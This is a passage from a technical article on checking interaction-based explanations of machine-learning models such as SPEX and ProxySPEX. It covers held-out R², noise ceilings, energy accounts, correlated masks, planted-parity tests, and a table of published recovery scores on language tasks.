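They acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. Its accuracy depends on how well the trees fit, and tuning the trees improves accuracy substantially but takes a lot of computation. For large inputs, the tuning tends to select many trees of depth 3, which rules out interactions above order 3 unless the correction supplies them. The variance bound does not strictly apply to the method as they run it, because they use the same masks to fit the trees and estimate the correction. In their tests, this worked better than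 splitting the masks.

The comparison may also be a limited guide to language models. In many of the tabular datasets, the model under study is itself an ensemble of boosted trees, which favours a tree surrogate. The model is of this kind in 24 of the 25 datasets with more than 25 features. The only language dataset has 14 features. ProxySHAP kept its lead on other kinds of model, including vision transformers and graph networks, but mostly with 25 features or fewer.

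The paper also uses artificial functions with 70 and 90 features, but these are sums of ANDs, which have the full hierarchy that trees need. None of its tests resembles Synthetic Peak. On a function like that, the trees would contribute almost nothing, so any success would have to come from the correction, which the paper advises leaving out in that setting. That advice is meant to minimise the total error over all interactions. A researcher who wants only the few largest interactions could still compute the corrections and keep only the extreme values.

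## Measuring reconstruction error on held-out masks

To find out whether a recovered list of interactions explains the model, a researcher can query the model on masks that played no part in the recovery and compare the outputs with the surrogate's predictions. The procedure is the same for SPEX, LASSO and the tree methods:

1. Draw at least 1,000 new masks, keeping each feature with probability one half.
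2. Query the model on these masks in random order, and query about 200 of them a second time.
3. Compute the surrogate's prediction for each mask.
4. Calculate R² and a 95% interval.
5. Score two simpler predictors on the same masks: a constant (the average output in the recovery queries) and a linear fit with one term per feature.
6. Estimate the noise ceiling from the repeated queries.

These 1,200 queries add about 4% to the number of queries in a SPEX run with 27,648 masks. They can nearly double the number in a small ProxySPEX run, but that is still much better than publishing interactions that the model does not have.

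The constant predictor should score about zero. Comparing the full surrogate with the linear fit shows how much the interactions contribute. If the linear fit scores 0.54 and the full surrogate 0.55, the interactions barely improve the predictions.

Scores with a different denominator are not comparable with this R². In an experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Thies and colleagues divide by the average squared output instead of the variance. If a log-probability has a mean of −3 and a variance of 1, its average square is 10, so a surrogate that always predicts −3 scores 0.90 on their scale, even though its ordinary R² is 0.

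### How many masks

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, derive a standard error for held-out R². It allows for the fact that the average squared error and the variance come from the same outputs and therefore tend to rise and fall together. For a fixed surrogate whose predictions and errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error on T test masks is about

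2(1 − R²) √(R²/T)

For an R² of 0.55, the standard error is 0.021 with 1,000 held-out masks and 0.007 with 10,000, which gives 95% intervals of 0.51 to 0.59 and 0.54 to 0.56. A thousand masks are therefore enough to tell a poor recovery from a good one.

Comparing two surrogates takes fewer masks if both are tested on the same ones, because much of the chance variation cancels. Suppose a linear fit explains 45% of the variance and adding interactions explains another 10%. With 1,000 shared masks, the standard error of the difference in explained variance is about 0.013. With a separate 1,000 masks for each surrogate, it would be 0.031.

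The formula is unreliable when a few extreme outputs dominate the variance. If one mask in a hundred lowers the log-probability by 26, a test set of 1,000 contains about ten such masks, give or take three, and the estimated variance changes by about a third from one test set to the next. A bootstrap avoids the normal assumption by redrawing the test masks with replacement a thousand times and recalculating R² each time, but it cannot correct for a kind of mask missing from the test set.

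### Why the queried masks are not a test

Adding a term to a surrogate improves its fit to the masks it was fitted on, even if the term is useless. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) gives formulas for how well a least-squares fit predicts new cases. Suppose 200 terms, chosen in advance, could explain 55% of the variance if their coefficients were exact. Fitted to 1,300 masks, they would explain about 62% of the variance on those masks and 47% on new ones. With 27,648 masks, the two figures would be almost equal.

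Searching for the terms makes the gap much larger. With 100 features, there are 166,750 candidate terms up to order 3. If the score is pure noise and the surrogate uses the 200 terms that best fit 5,000 masks, a least-squares fit to those masks gives an R² of roughly 0.34 on them and −0.24 on fresh ones.

Another problem is that holding back some of the structured masks does not provide a fair test. In the three-feature aliasing example, the surrogate that gives feature 1 a coefficient of 0.6 predicts all four queried outputs perfectly, but its R² over all eight masks is zero.

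The same happens in SPEX, although its shifts and three matrices separate many more terms. For 100 features, Kang and colleagues use 24 matrix rows and 40 shifts. Every mask they query is a sum of some of these 64 rows and shifts, so each set of features has the same parity as at least 2^36 − 1 others, about 69 billion, on all 31,488 queries. No split of those queries into training and test masks can distinguish these sets, but a random mask gives any two of them different parities half of the time.

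When inputs have very few features, newly drawn test masks may repeat masks already used for recovery. Kang and colleagues use 16,128 queries for inputs of 8 to 11 words, which have at most 2,048 possible masks. The recovery has therefore already used nearly every test mask, and a high R² shows little about unseen masks. It would be simpler to query every mask and compute the exact transform.

### Choosing the number of terms

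Researchers can also overfit the test masks by using them to decide how many terms to keep. Suppose the first 50 terms of a ranked list give a true R² of 0.55, and the next 200, each with a coefficient of 0.03 in the surrogate, neither raise nor lower it on average. On 1,000 test masks, the measured R² will still vary by chance as terms are added, and its highest value will overstate the true R² by about 0.014 on average.

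Selecting individual terms by their test score is worse. If 200 false terms each have a coefficient of 0.03, about 48 of them will by chance improve the predictions on 1,000 test masks. Keeping those 48 raises the measured R² from 0.55 to 0.59 while lowering the true R² to 0.51.

Making these choices on a separate set of random masks avoids the problem. Cross-validation on the recovery queries also works if the queried masks are random, as they are in Butler and colleagues' work. The final test masks should be used only once.

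### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect surrogate cannot predict random variation in the model's output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models can give different results for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and found that the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. One cause is that requests from different users share a processor, which can change how the arithmetic is rounded.

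This noise is often small when the score is a log-probability. It can be large when the score is computed from sampled text, for example by checking whether one sampled answer is correct.

Write each measured output as f(m) plus independent noise of variance σ². The best possible surrogate predicts f(m) exactly, so its average squared error is σ². The highest R² it can expect is

noise ceiling = 1 − σ² / (variance of the measured outputs)

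Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019) derive the same limit for laboratory data in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*. For masks queried twice, half the average squared difference between the two outputs estimates σ². The average is halved because both outputs contain noise.

Suppose the measured outputs have a variance of 2.0 and the average squared difference is 0.4. Then σ² is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.90. If the surrogate has an R² of 0.55, it explains 0.55/0.90, or 61%, of the variance that a perfect surrogate would explain. Noise accounts for 10% of the measured variance, and missing or wrong coefficients account for the other 35%. If the noise is normally distributed, an estimate of the ceiling from 200 repeated masks has a standard error of about 0.01.

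Averaging several queries per mask raises both the R² and its ceiling. With four queries for each test mask, the noise variance falls to 0.05, the same surrogate's R² rises to 0.595 and the ceiling rises to 0.973, so the surrogate still reaches 61% of the ceiling. A researcher should therefore compare an R² with the ceiling for the same number of queries per mask.

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) describes another common mistake, confusing the limit on R² with the limit on correlation. In this example, the correlation between two runs over the same masks is 0.90, which is the ceiling for R². The highest correlation a surrogate can have with one run is the square root of that, 0.95. Using the first run to predict the second gives an R² of 0.80 because both runs are noisy, so a good surrogate can score higher.

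The repeated masks should be a random sample of the test masks. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that, in four open models, token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. A model is often almost certain of its own answer to the intact prompt, so repeating only that prompt may underestimate the noise. With log-probabilities, however, even small changes near 0 can produce large noise, since a change in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 shifts the log-probability by 0.69.

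The timing of the repeats also affects the ceiling. Providers sometimes change the model or hardware behind an endpoint, and Chauvin and colleagues detected nine likely changes at one provider, Fireworks, in about four endpoint-years of monitoring. If all the repeats come after such a change, the researcher will count the change as noise and set the ceiling too low. Maier and colleagues derive the same bias for brain recordings whose underlying signal differs between repeats. Back-to-back repeats may share the same conditions and make the ceiling too high. Mixing recovery queries, test queries and repeats in random order reduces both risks.

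A sparse surrogate may fall short of a high ceiling, because the ceiling accounts for noise but not for the tail.

### What a negative R² means

A surrogate has a negative R² when the combined energy of its errors exceeds the variance of the outputs, which means it predicts worse than a constant. Missing terms alone cannot cause this if the other coefficients are right, because even a surrogate with only the correct constant scores zero. Possible causes include overfitting and a wrong constant. An offset of one standard deviation in the constant lowers R² by 1.

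Plotting the outputs against the predictions helps separate the causes. If the points lie close to a straight line, the surrogate has the right shape but the wrong scale or offset. For example, if a decoding error tripled every coefficient except the constant, the predictions would correlate perfectly with the outputs, but R² would be −3.

The surrogate may also have been built for different masks. On the longest movie reviews in Kang and colleagues' tests, SHAP scored −17.31, so its average squared error was about 18 times the variance, while a linear fit to uniform masks scored 0.59. SHAP gives most weight to masks that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing, and its values are meant to add up to the output on the full input. The negative score means that these values do not predict the output on half-masked text, but they may still be correct Shapley values.

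### What a good R² can hide

In the earlier example of a ten-word AND worth 4 and a single word worth 1, a surrogate that omits the AND has a true R² of 0.94. Only one uniform mask in 1,024 triggers the AND, so a test set of 1,000 masks has a 38% chance of containing none that do. On such a test set, the surrogate's measured R² is 1.00, although its prediction for the intact text is off by 4.

The error on a single mask can be large even when the average error is this small, because the missing terms can all have the same sign on that mask. If K missing coefficients have equal size and a combined energy of E, the error there can reach √(K × E). For the AND, K is 1,023 and E is 0.0156, which gives an error of about 4.

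Adding more uniform test masks helps only slowly, because the chance that such a mask keeps at least 90 words of a 100-word text is about 1 in 10^17. The table shows how the same surrogate performs when each word is more likely to stay in the text.

| Chance of keeping each word | Masks that trigger the AND | Typical (root-mean-square) error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 3% | 0.7 | 0.30 |
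| 90% | 35% | 2.4 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 60% | 3.1 | −1.46 |
| 100% (intact text) | 100% | 4.0 | undefined |

### Testing near the intact input

The simplest remedy is to compare the surrogate with the model on the unmasked input, which takes one query, or a few if the output is noisy. Repeating the comparison with each feature removed in turn takes another 100 queries for a 100-word text. In the AND example, removing any of the ten words lowers the model's score by 4, while the surrogate predicts no change. These 101 queries always reveal this error, while 1,000 uniform masks have a 38% chance of missing it.

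Removing one feature at a time can miss redundant evidence, such as a fact that appears three times in a document, so the test should also include masks that remove several features. It could use 200 masks at each of several levels, such as 70%, 90% and 95% of features kept, with the error reported separately for each. Alternatively, it could make every number of kept features equally likely, as Thies and colleagues do. With 100 features, about 109 of 1,000 such masks would keep at least 90.

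These results should be kept separate from the R² on uniform masks, because Parseval's identity connects only the uniform score to the coefficients. Giving the typical error in the units of the output also helps, because when a model's confidence is almost the same on every near-complete mask, the variance is tiny and even a harmless error can produce a very low R².

Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues do test masks close to the intact input, but to check whether the surrogate can find influential features. They use it to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, then remove them and measure how much the model's output changes. This test does not compare the predicted change with the actual one, and it leaves out the features that the surrogate misses. In the AND example with r = 1, the surrogate would select the word worth 1, and the test would record a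 change of 1 without showing that ten other words are each worth 4.

### Reporting results for many inputs

Averaging over inputs can hide complete failures. If 14 inputs score 0.90 and six score 0.23, the mean is 0.70, although no input scores near that. A single extreme score can also make mostly good results look poor. Nineteen scores of 0.90 and one of −17.3 have a mean of about zero.

Pooling masks from different inputs into one R² is worse, because differences between the inputs' average outputs then count as variance explained. If the averages have a variance of 3 and masking adds a variance of 1, a surrogate that only predicts each input's average gets a pooled R² of 0.75, even though its R² on each input is zero.

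The precision of a mean R² over inputs usually depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of test masks. Kang and colleagues use 20 movie reviews in each length group. If R² varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean has a standard error of 0.045, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 masks per review hardly reduces it. It would be better to use the extra queries on more reviews. Researchers should also report the median, the lowest scores and the number of inputs on which the surrogate does no better than the linear fit.

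## Checking where the spectral energy lies

The surrogate in the noise-ceiling example has an R² of 0.55 on outputs with a variance of 2.0. This leaves 0.9 of the variance unexplained, with 0.2 due to noise and 0.7 due to missing or wrong coefficients. The 0.7 could come from a few large six-word interactions that the decoder cannot return, from a million tiny terms, or from real terms with the wrong sizes. R² is the same in all three cases, but raising the order limit would help only in the first.

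Users of published tools have to check for themselves where the spectral energy lies. SPEX runs its bin and correlation checks during decoding, and Kang and colleagues score the finished surrogate by its held-out R². Neither public implementation of SPEX reports the checks below. Most take a few lines of code, and several can reuse the 1,000 held-out masks and 200 repeats from the R² test. A researcher who changes the surrogate in response to these checks needs new masks for the final score.

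### An energy account

Parseval's identity gives the size of the tail by subtraction:

tail = output variance − noise variance − Σ F(k)², summed over the recovered non-constant sets

The last term is hard to estimate because the true F(k) are unknown. Squaring an estimate adds the variance of its error on average, so the sum of squared estimates is too high and the estimated tail is too small. For 200 terms that SPEX has measured with a standard deviation of 0.007, the excess is only 0.01. It is far larger when the method has chosen the terms because they fit well. In the earlier pure-noise example, the squared coefficients of the 200 best-fitting terms add up to 24% of the variance, although the data contain no signal. LASSO has the opposite bias because its penalty shrinks the coefficients.

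Measuring the same 200 sets on fresh masks removes the effect of choosing them, but not the effect of squaring. With 1,000 masks and an output variance of 2.0, each estimate has an error variance of about 0.002, so the 200 squares are too high by 0.4 in total. Splitting the masks into two halves solves this, because the errors in the two halves are independent:

1. On each fresh mask, subtract the surrogate's prediction from the output. Average the squares of these errors.
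2. For each recovered set, including the constant, average the error times the parity sign, separately in each half. Both averages estimate F(k) − F̂(k).
3. Multiply the two averages for each set and add up the products. This estimates the energy of the coefficient errors on the list, without the upward bias.
4. Subtract that sum and the noise variance from the average in step 1. The remainder is the tail.

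Suppose the average squared error is 0.90, the noise variance is 0.20 and the sum of products is 0.05. The tail is then 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.05 if the errors are roughly normal. Nearly all of the missing 0.7 belongs to sets not on the list, so refitting the listed coefficients would help little.

This account of the spectral energy needs no queries beyond the held-out test. It cannot show whether the recovery missed one large term or a million small ones, or the order of the missing terms.

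### Pairs of correlated masks

A researcher can measure how energy is distributed over orders without recovering a single coefficient. Draw a uniform mask m and make a second mask m′ from it. For each feature, copy the bit from m with probability ρ, and otherwise draw a new random bit. Query the model on both and compute the covariance of the two outputs over many such pairs. O'Donnell calls the corresponding average product noise stability and proves the formula behind it, which for the covariance reads

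Cov(f(m), f(m′)) = Σ ρ^|k| F(k)², summed over all non-empty k

Each feature in a parity contributes a factor of ρ, because a copied bit agrees with the original and a redrawn bit agrees only half the time. Products of different parities average to zero. The review sentence has energy 2 at order 1 and 9 at order 2, so ρ = 0.5 gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25, compared with a variance of 11.

Subtracting the surrogate's prediction from each output first gives a profile of the missing energy instead. The covariance of the errors is the same sum with F(k) − F̂(k) in place of F(k). Noise that is independent across queries does not bias either covariance. Querying the same mask twice is the case ρ = 1, where the covariance equals the variance without noise.

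The table shows what fraction of the energy at each order remains in the covariance.

| Order of the energy | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.08 |

One value of ρ is not enough to show which orders hold the missing energy. If half of it is in pairs and half is at order 50, the fraction at ρ = 0.8 is 0.32, almost the same as the 0.33 it would be if all the energy were at order 5. At ρ = 0.95, the fractions are 0.49 and 0.77, respectively.

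The held-out masks can serve as the first member of each pair, so each value of ρ requires 1,000 extra queries. In the running example, each covariance then has a standard error of about 0.03, compared with a missing energy of 0.7. That is precise enough to fit nonnegative energies for three or four broad bands of orders, but not to tell order 5 from order 6, because their curves are too similar.

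Setting ρ to −1 removes every kept feature and restores every removed one. The covariance is then the energy at even orders minus the energy at odd orders, which is 9 − 2 = 7 for the review sentence. This takes another 1,000 queries and can separate neighbouring orders, such as single words and pairs, that are hard to distinguish using the other values of ρ.

Like the energy account, the profile does not show how many terms there are, since the energy at order 5 could come from one coefficient or from thousands.

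### A separate R² for each order

Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, score recovery one order at a time. They use GB1, a protein domain for which an earlier experiment had measured the fitness of 149,361 of the 160,000 possible amino-acid combinations at four positions. Choosing one replacement amino acid at each position gives four binary features and 16 variants. When the experiment covered all 16, the transform gives the exact coefficients, which they compare with those of a trained model's predictions. For order d the score is

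R²_d = 1 − Σ (F̂(k) − F(k))² / Σ (F(k) − F̄_d)²

Both sums run over the sets of order d in all the groups of 16 variants used for testing, and F̄_d is the mean coefficient at that order.

Four kinds of neural network, each trained with 20 random seeds, had average scores of 0.54 to 0.64 at order 1, 0.49 to 0.68 at order 2, 0.12 to 0.23 at order 3 and −0.04 to 0.05 at order 4. The training data contained only variants with up to two mutations, which probably explains part of the decline. A linear model scored 0.41 at order 1 and about zero at every higher order.

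For masked inputs, the denominator in the formula should be Σ F(k)². The original denominator is zero at order 2 for the all-pairs score over 100 words, which has the same coefficient on every pair, so R²_2 is undefined. With Σ F(k)², the score is the share of energy recovered at that order.

With 100 features the exact coefficients are out of reach, but correlated masks supply both sums. The covariances of the outputs give the energy in each band of orders, and the covariances of the errors give the energy that the surrogate gets wrong. The running example might divide like this:

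| Orders | Energy in the output | Energy in the errors | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 6 and above | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| All | 1.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

This surrogate captures single-word effects very well but misses most of the interactions. A surrogate that was mediocre at both could also have an overall score of 0.61.

### Flipping one feature at a time

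The average sensitivity that Hahn and Rofin use in their theory of transformers is also easy to measure. Take a random mask, flip one randomly chosen feature, and record the squared change in the output. Then

average sensitivity = (n/4) × (mean squared change after a flip − mean squared change on a repeat)

The average order, which statisticians call the mean dimension, is the sum of the features' total effects divided by the noise-free variance. A feature's total effect is the variance from all terms that include it. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) points out that the mean dimension combines 2^n − 1 variance components but can be computed from just the n total effects and the overall variance. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) uses it to study where interactions in networks come from.

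The subtraction in the formula is essential when the score is noisy. In the running example, the mean squared difference between two queries of the same mask is 0.4. With 100 features, omitting the subtraction adds 10 to the average sensitivity and 5.6 to the average order, so a model that mostly uses single words would seem to depend on six-word interactions. Even with the subtraction, 200 repeats leave a standard error of almost 0.6 in the average order, so 1,000 repeats are safer. Correlated pairs do not have this problem.

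A thousand flips of held-out masks take 1,000 queries. Flipping every feature in turn on 100 masks takes 10,000, but it also gives, for each feature, the total energy of all the sets that contain it. Computed on the surrogate's errors, these totals show which words take part in the missing terms. The flips of one mask share a baseline output, so their errors are correlated. The standard error should therefore be computed from the variation between the 100 masks, not as if the 10,000 flips were independent.

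The average order also limits how much energy can be at high orders. O'Donnell derives such a limit from Markov's inequality, and it can be tightened slightly because every non-constant term has order at least 1. Under the tighter limit, if the average order is 2, at most 20% of the energy can be at order 6 or above.

A function can have a high average order even when most of its energy is at low orders. The majority function, for example, has most of its energy at order 1. A high average is therefore a reason to measure how the energy is spread across orders, using correlated masks.

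### Testing one reported interaction

A particular interaction can be tested without knowing anything else about the spectrum. With N fresh uniform masks, the estimate of its Fourier coefficient is

(1/N) Σₘ (−1)^⟨k,m⟩ (output(m) − g(m))

Here g(m) is the surrogate's prediction with the term for k left out. Subtracting it makes the estimate more precise without changing what the average estimates. The standard error is the standard deviation of the N products divided by √N. In the running example with N = 1,000, the subtraction reduces the standard error from 0.045 to 0.030.

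The masks must be new and uniform, because the structured masks behind the original estimate would reproduce any aliasing in it.

All the reported terms can be tested on the same fresh masks, but testing many terms requires a stricter threshold. Among 200 sets whose true coefficients are zero, about ten would appear significant in an ordinary 5% test. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues apply this method to 57 planned comparisons, in four groups.

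For 200 terms, an estimate must be at least 3.7 standard errors from zero to pass the first threshold. With 1,000 masks, the estimate for a coefficient of 0.1 averages 3.3 standard errors from zero, so it would often fail. With 2,000 masks, it averages 4.7 and passes about 85% of the time.

A failed test does not prove that the interaction is absent. An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.04 to 0.08. Converting the estimate to another index can widen that range. For a five-word Banzhaf interaction, the conversion multiplies the standard error by 32, from 0.03 to about 1. The test also covers only the sets someone chooses to check, so it can remove false interactions from a list but cannot find missing ones.

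### Repeating the recovery

Rerunning the whole recovery with new randomness shows which reported terms depend on chance. SPEX needs new matrices and ProxySPEX needs new random masks, so rerunning either method takes as many queries as the first run. Refitting the trees on the old masks with a new random seed tests the fitting step but not the choice of masks.

SPEX users can get part of this information from the decoding the software already does. For each set it decodes, the software could record how many of its three matrices yielded that set. Users should start direct testing with the sets found under only one matrix.

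The overlap between two runs also gives a rough count of the terms within reach, by the method that ecologists use to count fish. If one run finds A terms, the other finds B, and S terms appear in both, the estimated total is

A × B / S

Comparing two runs can show that a recovery has stalled. In the earlier example of 1,000 equal coefficients, SPEX finds only about 70. A second run with new matrices also finds about 70, of which about five were in the first list. This overlap gives an estimate of 70 × 70 / 5 = 980 coefficients in total.

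The estimate assumes that every term is equally easy to find. In practice the large terms turn up in both runs, which makes the estimate too low. False terms rarely repeat, so they push it too high. The estimate also leaves out anything the method cannot find, such as six-word interactions with the published SPEX decoder, so a list that is stable across runs can still be badly incomplete.

An unstable term is not necessarily false either. A real coefficient near the detection limit may appear in only half of the runs.

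### Energy left in the bins

SPEX subtracts each recovered term from its bins, so what remains when it stops is whatever the list fails to explain. Write R_i(j) for the remainder of bin j under shift i. For one matrix with 36 groups of masks (one unshifted and 35 shifted), the leftover energy is

(1/36) Σᵢ Σⱼ R_i(j)²

By Parseval's identity, this equals the surrogate's average squared error on the masks that SPEX queried for that matrix. A user with the saved outputs can therefore calculate it without running the decoder or making another query.

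Leftover energy that clearly exceeds the noise variance is a reliable warning. A small leftover is weaker evidence of a good fit, because structured masks make a poor test set. If the leftover is small but the error on fresh uniform masks is large, the likely cause is aliasing or overfitting.

The spread of the leftover energy over the bins can show whether a large coefficient was missed, which the energy account cannot. A dense tail and query noise fill all 256 bins about equally. If the leftover is 0.9, each bin has about 0.0035, and averaging over the 36 groups keeps the chance variation to roughly a quarter of that. One unrecovered coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.01 to its bin, raising it to almost four times the usual energy, and does the same to one bin under each of the other two matrices. SPEX may be unable to identify the term, for instance because it involves six words, but the three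 bins still show that a large term is present. Raising the order limit is worth the queries in that case, but probably not when all the bins have similar energy.

### Planting a known parity

An analyst can test any recovery by adding an interaction of known size to the recorded outputs. The analyst chooses three features at random, adds 0.1 times their parity to every output, and runs the recovery again. Because the transform is linear, this raises the coefficient for those three features by 0.1 and leaves the rest of the spectrum, the noise and the aliasing unchanged.

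Repeating this for 100 random sets at each order and size gives a detection rate and takes computing time but no queries. If the recovery finds 95 of 100 planted three-word terms of size 0.2, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%, and the recovery has probably missed few such terms in the model. When interference is high, SPEX would find far fewer planted five-word terms of size 0.1, so the absence of such terms from its list would be very weak evidence that the model has none.

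Terms should be planted one at a time, or at most a few together, because a hundred extra terms could themselves stall peeling. For tree surrogates, planting ANDs too is useful, because a test with only isolated parities would understate how well trees do on interactions whose subsets also have coefficients.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues run a simpler version. They build artificial functions with energy at a single order, a four-feature parity function, and a series of functions whose energy shifts in steps from order 1 to order 4. Their method returns the planted orders every time. However, the functions have no noise and the method uses all 16 values, so correct code is guaranteed to succeed, which makes this an easier test than planting a term in real outputs.

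The test with planted terms is still easier than the real task in one respect, because each term is added after the model has produced its output and so has the same strength on every mask. When a model's confidence is already near its maximum, an interaction may have no further visible effect, and planted terms do not reproduce this.

The opposite control is to shuffle the outputs among the masks, which destroys every interaction, and count how many interactions the method still returns. For methods that use random masks, this count roughly estimates how many terms on a real list could be due to chance. Trees with a fixed cutoff of 200 coefficients will return 200 even on shuffled outputs, so for them the sizes of the coefficients matter more than the count.

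### Testing whether a short list could exist

A large tail may mean that the method has missed a small set of coefficients that holds most of the energy, or that no such set exists. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how few queries are needed to answer such questions. A standard sparsity tester must accept functions with at most s non-zero coefficients and reject those far from any such function. Yaroslavtsev and Zhou note that this task is trivial for noisy spectra, because nearly every coefficient is non-zero and the tester can reject without making any queries.

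The useful quantity is the energy outside the s largest coefficients, which is the smallest tail that any list of s terms could have. Yaroslavtsev and Zhou estimate it by sorting coefficients into random bins and adding up the energy of the s fullest ones. They get the energy of a bin from pairs of masks. In the notation used for SPEX, with m a uniform mask and ℓ a random string of b bits,

average of (−1)^⟨j,ℓ⟩ f(m) f(m + Mᵀℓ) = Σ F(k)², summed over all k with Mk = j

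Coefficients of 0.3 and −0.3, which cancel in SPEX's own bins, add up to 0.18 here.

The number of queries grows like s/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed error as a share of the average squared output, and does not depend on the number of features. For s = 200 and ε = 0.1, that is 2 million queries before constants and logarithms. Allowing an error of 0.3 reduces this to about 25,000, close to the number in a full SPEX run, but the answer is then too imprecise to be much use. The proven lower bound for methods that fix their queries in advance is only of order √s, or about 14 here. *Structure of sparse Boolean functions over Abelian groups* (2024) asks, in a more general setting, whether a stronger lower bound holds for methods that adapt their queries as they go.

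Newer testers do not solve the practical problem. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) gives a tester for polynomials with at most k terms and degree at most d. Its query count includes a dk³ term, which is 40 million when k = 200 and d = 5. The tester also requires query errors below 1/2^(2^n), which is about 10^−308 for only ten variables, and no language model is that precise.

*Exponential Quantum Advantage in Testing Fourier Dimensionality* (2026) gives a tester for a related property, whether a function depends on its input only through k parities. The tester also accepts functions close to having the property and needs about 2^(k/2)/ε classical queries. That is practical for k = 20, but even a purely additive score over 100 words depends on 100 separate parities, which would require about 10^15/ε queries.

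A cruder but feasible test uses groups of four masks, three drawn at random and a fourth that keeps exactly the features kept by an odd number of the three. It multiplies the surrogate's errors on the four masks and averages the product over many groups. Products of four parities average to zero unless all four are over the same set, so the average estimates the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficient errors. Dividing this sum by the square of the errors' total energy gives 1/K if the energy is split equally among K terms.

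In the running example, 2,000 groups require 8,000 queries and give this ratio a standard error of about 0.04. Five equal missing terms would produce a ratio of 0.2, which is easy to detect. More than about nine are hard to distinguish from a million, and a few extreme outputs can make the average unreliable. A researcher can therefore use the test to detect that a handful of large terms are missing, but not to determine whether a list of 200 would have been enough.

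## How much variance published recoveries left unexplained

Published recoveries rarely include a check of where the missing energy lies, but several include a held-out R². For SPEX on inputs with at least 64 features, the average R² values range from 0.48 to 0.87, which leaves 13% to 52% of the variance unexplained.

### SPEX with its full query budget

Kang and colleagues ran SPEX with b = 8 on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small text classifier, classifies movie reviews as positive or negative, and the features are words.

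In the other two tasks, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model, answers questions. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage, and the features are the passage's words. HotpotQA questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features are sentences. Each of these tasks has 100 examples.

In the table, the linear fit is a ridge regression with one term per feature, fit on uniform masks. The last column is SPEX's lead over the linear fit divided by the variance the linear fit leaves unexplained.

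| Task and number of features | Terms recovered | R², linear fit | R², SPEX | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 370 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reviews, 16–31 | 209 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 88% |
| Reviews, 32–63 | 150 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 78% |
| Reviews, 64–127 | 118 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 62% |
| Reviews, 128–255 | 114 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 51% |
| Reviews, 256–511 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 37% |
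| Reviews, 512–1,023 | 86 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 31% |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 29% |
| DROP, 32–63 | 77 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 41% |
| DROP, 64–127 | 56 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 30% |
| DROP, 128–255 | 59 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 42% |
| DROP, 256–511 | 57 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 7% |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 13% |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 108 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 79% |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 96 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 35% |
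| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 79 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 22% |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 73 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 21% |

The number of recovered terms falls as reviews get longer, but the share of variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained rises from 16% on the shortest reviews to 41% on the longest. Unless noise accounts for that increase, interactions matter more in long reviews, and the drop in recovered terms does not mean the model is getting simpler.

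The perfect score on the shortest reviews is also less impressive than it looks, because the recovered lists contain 37% of all possible coefficients on average. For longer inputs, Kang and colleagues point out that only about 10^−100 percent of the surrogate's coefficients are non-zero. This doesn't show that the model itself is sparse, because SPEX has only 768 bins to decode and would return a similarly tiny fraction of the spectrum even for a dense function.

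DROP is the hardest of the three tasks. On passages of 256 to 511 words, 57 recovered terms beat the linear fit by only four points. The paper gives averages without their spread, and each DROP group has only about 20 passages, so some of the variation between 0.48 and 0.67 may be due to chance.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats SPEX's 20% gain over single-feature methods as verification that SPEX describes the model accurately. A gain over a weak baseline doesn't measure fit, however. On the longest reviews, SPEX's R² of 0.71 is 20% higher than the single-feature 0.59, but it still leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.

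### SPEX with fewer queries

The results above used between 16,128 and 43,008 queries per input. Butler and colleagues compared SPEX, ProxySPEX and LASSO at much smaller budgets, from 2 to 8 times n log₂ n queries. Near the top of that range, SPEX was competitive with LASSO, which uses only single features. The gap between ProxySPEX and LASSO kept growing with more queries. On reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the queries, but it was only three to five times faster overall because fitting the trees took time.

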